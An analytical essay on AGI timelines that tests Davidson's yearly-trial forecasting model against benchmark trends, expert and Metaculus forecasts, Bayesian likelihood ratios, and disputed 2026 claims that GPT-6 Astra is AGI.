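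The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at about 150. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts Astra at 167. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. The index covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks, but it has the faults of the tests it combines. Sarma and colleagues describe tests that within months could no longer distinguish the best systems, and training data that contained test questions. On one popular test, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test.

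Neither scale has a defined threshold for AGI. If the trend continues, a forecaster can say when the index will pass 200, but not what a system with that score will be unable to do.

Sarma and colleagues describe a definition of AGI that does specify an endpoint. Dan Hendrycks and others published it in 2025, basing it on a psychological theory that divides human cognition into ten domains. A score of 100% represents the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029.

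This is the calculation Davidson had in mind, but it rests on only two observations, and the total score can be high even when an ability is missing. GPT-5's profile was very uneven, with a serious deficit in long-term memory. If one domain stays near zero while the others reach their maximum, the score levels off at about 90%. The threshold for AGI is also lower than Davidson's, which requires AI to match any human at no greater cost.

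So his condition for setting the model aside is only partly met. Researchers have fair evidence that AI systems are improving quickly, but much weaker evidence about how far those systems are from AGI. Together, this is still far more evidence than the isolated forecaster has, and it would be odd to ignore it.

### Other forecasts and their targets

Forecasters who do use it expect AGI much sooner, though they are rarely forecasting the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of experts, reported a median of 2050 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability for agreement by then that AGI exists was 80%, so the experts' chance of AGI by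 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. (This is approximate, because medians taken across a panel do not multiply exactly.)

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, put the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median was about 2033 earlier that year and about 2070 in 2020. They warn that Metaculus's need for checkable criteria makes its target easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, although some of the criteria involve robots and Davidson's definition does not.

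The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Its models use a demanding target, AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that by early 2026 the group had moved its median dates later, towards 2030. Opinion seems to have moved the other way since then. In October 2026, thezvi wrote in *AI #190* that expected dates for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, kept getting earlier.

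The table adds two forecasts from Sarma and colleagues' review: a 2023 survey of AI researchers and Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which uses the way performance improves with scale to estimate how much computing power transformative AI could require. The last column gives the yearly trial model's chance of AGI by the end of the median year, with trials starting in 2027 and *N* = 300.

| Forecast | Target | Median | Trial model by then |
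|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | about 2030 | 1.1% |
| Metaculus | A set of checkable tests | October 2032 | 1.6% |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Transformative AI | about 2033 | 1.9% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 5.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | 6.1% |

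Differences in definition account for some of the spread. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116 rather than 2047. But definitions can't explain the gap between the last two columns. The institute's target is about as broad as Davidson's, and its experts give it roughly a 40% chance by 2050, compared with 6% in the trial model.

Sarma and colleagues place Davidson's model in an appendix, alongside plans for copying a human brain in software and arguments about how evolution produced intelligence. They value it more as a "systematic outside-view check" than for its dates. Forecasts built from the same trends in computing and benchmarks may all be wrong for the same reason, and a forecast based on the history of technology is less likely to share that error.

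Sarma and colleagues misreport the results of Davidson's model. They say its central estimates range from the middle of the century to as early as the 2030s. Davidson's central estimate was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, and his most aggressive inputs gave 35%, so none of his three overall estimates reaches 50%. The error makes the model appear to agree with the forecasts it is meant to check. Sarma and colleagues explain that language models wrote most of the review's text, and that the researchers who corrected the drafts sometimes found separate concepts conflated.

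### From 4.6% to 50%

A forecaster who comes out of isolation in 2026 does not have to choose between the model and everything else. She can start from the model's probability and update it by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI comes by 2036)/(chance of the evidence if it does not)

A probability of 4.6% is odds of 0.046 to 0.954, or about 1 to 21. To reach 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, she needs evidence 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. The table shows the ratio required for other conclusions. Its last column starts from 2.9%, the probability that yearly trials alone give for 2026 to 2036.

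| Final chance of AGI by 2036 | Ratio needed from 4.6% | Ratio needed from 2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 21 | 33 |
| 80% | 83 | 134 |
| 90% | 187 | 301 |

She would expect rapid progress if AGI were ten years away, but the chance of seeing it in that case can't exceed 100%. The size of the ratio therefore depends on the chance of seeing the same progress without AGI following by 2036. For a ratio of 21, that chance must be below 5%.

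Informed people disagree about how likely recent progress would be if AGI were not close. Sarma and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of language models, argues that these systems lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Someone who agrees with him would not be surprised to see them pass many tests and still fall short of AGI. If she gives recent progress a 50% chance of happening without AGI by 2036, the ratio is at most 2, and her forecast rises to at most about 9%. Someone who thinks larger versions of present systems will be enough would find the same progress very hard to explain if AGI were not close. The model cannot settle which of them is right, but it shows how strong a claim the optimist needs to make.

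The factors for different pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if each piece adds something new. Suppose she assigns a factor of 5 to METR's horizons and another 5 to the Epoch index. Multiplying them gives 25, which raises her probability from 4.6% to 55%. But both measures rise whenever a company releases a better model. If the index adds no information beyond the horizons, the correct factor is 5 and the probability is 19%.

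### Counting computing power once

Growth in computing power is also easy to count twice. The 4.6% already reflects the fast growth that Davidson expected in research and in the largest training runs. A forecaster who starts from 4.6% and then raises her estimate because training runs have grown since 2020 counts that growth twice. She does the same if she updates fully on a forecast such as the Direct Approach, which depends on projected spending and cheaper chips.

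Davidson saw a version of this problem in his own model. He advised readers who had chosen a first-trial probability with fast-growing research in mind to give more weight to calendar years, because adding trials for that growth would count it twice.

To avoid counting growth in computing and research twice, a forecaster can start from the 2.9% that yearly trials give and treat all the growth as new evidence. She then needs a likelihood ratio of 33 to reach 50%, instead of 21, as the table shows. Alternatively, she can keep the 4.6%, which already accounts for the growth, and update only on progress that the growth would not have led her to expect. An example would be a system that does much better than earlier ones trained with the same computing power. In practice, few people could cleanly separate expected from unexpected progress, so starting from calendar years is safer.

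### Whether the trials have already ended

All these calculations assume that AGI has not arrived. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, some prominent people said that it had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes Huang as saying "AGI has arrived" and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "I do think we're there," but neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

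Astra's best-known result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose goals an AI system must work out without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores cover only one kind of task.

Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's claims, denied that Astra is AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports similar doubts among Australian specialists. By November, after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk had written that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), that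 no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots cannot match an untrained eight-year-old.

The remark about robots matters little because AGI, under Davidson's definition, has to perform cognitive tasks and needs no body. Driving is a better objection, since much of its difficulty is in perception and judgement, and Davidson lists automated driving among the possible parts of AGI. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be superhuman mathematics but would not be enough, because his definition requires virtually every cognitive task at no more than the human cost. Nobody quoted here claims to have shown that AI meets this standard, so 2026 still looks like a failed trial.

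Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the meaning of "AGI" "has slipped" since the days when only technical papers used the term. This is a practical problem for the trial model because if a forecaster chooses a first-trial probability for a very demanding goal and then accepts an easier one as success, her probability is for a different event from the one she counts.

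Even a small doubt about the outcome can swamp the forecast. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the claim that AGI arrived in 2026. Her chance that AGI exists by the end of 2036 is then

10% + 90% × 2.6% ≈ 12%

and most of it has nothing to do with the next ten years. Once her doubt exceeds about 2.6%, it matters more than everything the yearly model predicts for the decade.

If she accepted the claim, that would not refute the model. With *N* = 300, the model puts the chance of AGI arriving within 70 years of 1956 at 19%. The forecast made at the end of 2020 would look worse, since it put the chance for the following six years at only 1.6%.

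### How much weight to give it

The best reason to keep the model is that no rival has a proven record of forecasting AGI. AGI has not arrived on any agreed definition, so nobody can check who forecasts it well. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters have also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked. A starting estimate that ignores the latest systems is at least unaffected by excitement about them, and confident forecasters who begin from it have to explain what evidence changed their estimate and by how much.

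Some people who work on AI safety suspect that funders have relied far too heavily on the model. They argue that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation, as in Alan Turing's test, was also a long-standing aim of AI, and that the model did not indicate how soon such machines would come. With trials counted from 1956, the model gives an 18% chance of reaching that goal by 2023 if *N* = 300, and a 58% chance if *N* = 50. If researchers did reach it in 2023, and if it belongs in the same class as artificial general intelligence, their success favours the higher first-trial probability (*N* = 50) over the lower one (*N* = 300) by about three to one.

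Davidson could reply that holding a conversation is a narrower goal and deserved a higher first-trial probability from the start. Even accepting the critics' point would not fix the model. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the 70 failures still keep the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 under 8%, and no choice of *N* lets the forecaster update on the fact that a machine can now hold a conversation.

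Averaging can also give the model too much weight. Someone whose reading of the evidence points to 50% might average that with Davidson's 4.6% and get 27%. That treats the isolated forecaster, who has not seen the evidence, as an expert who has seen it and disagrees. A person who started from 4.6% and then updated on the evidence has no reason to move back towards 4.6% unless she doubts her own estimate of how strong the evidence is. Davidson himself says that the more confident readers are in evidence about how AI systems work, the less they should rely on his numbers.
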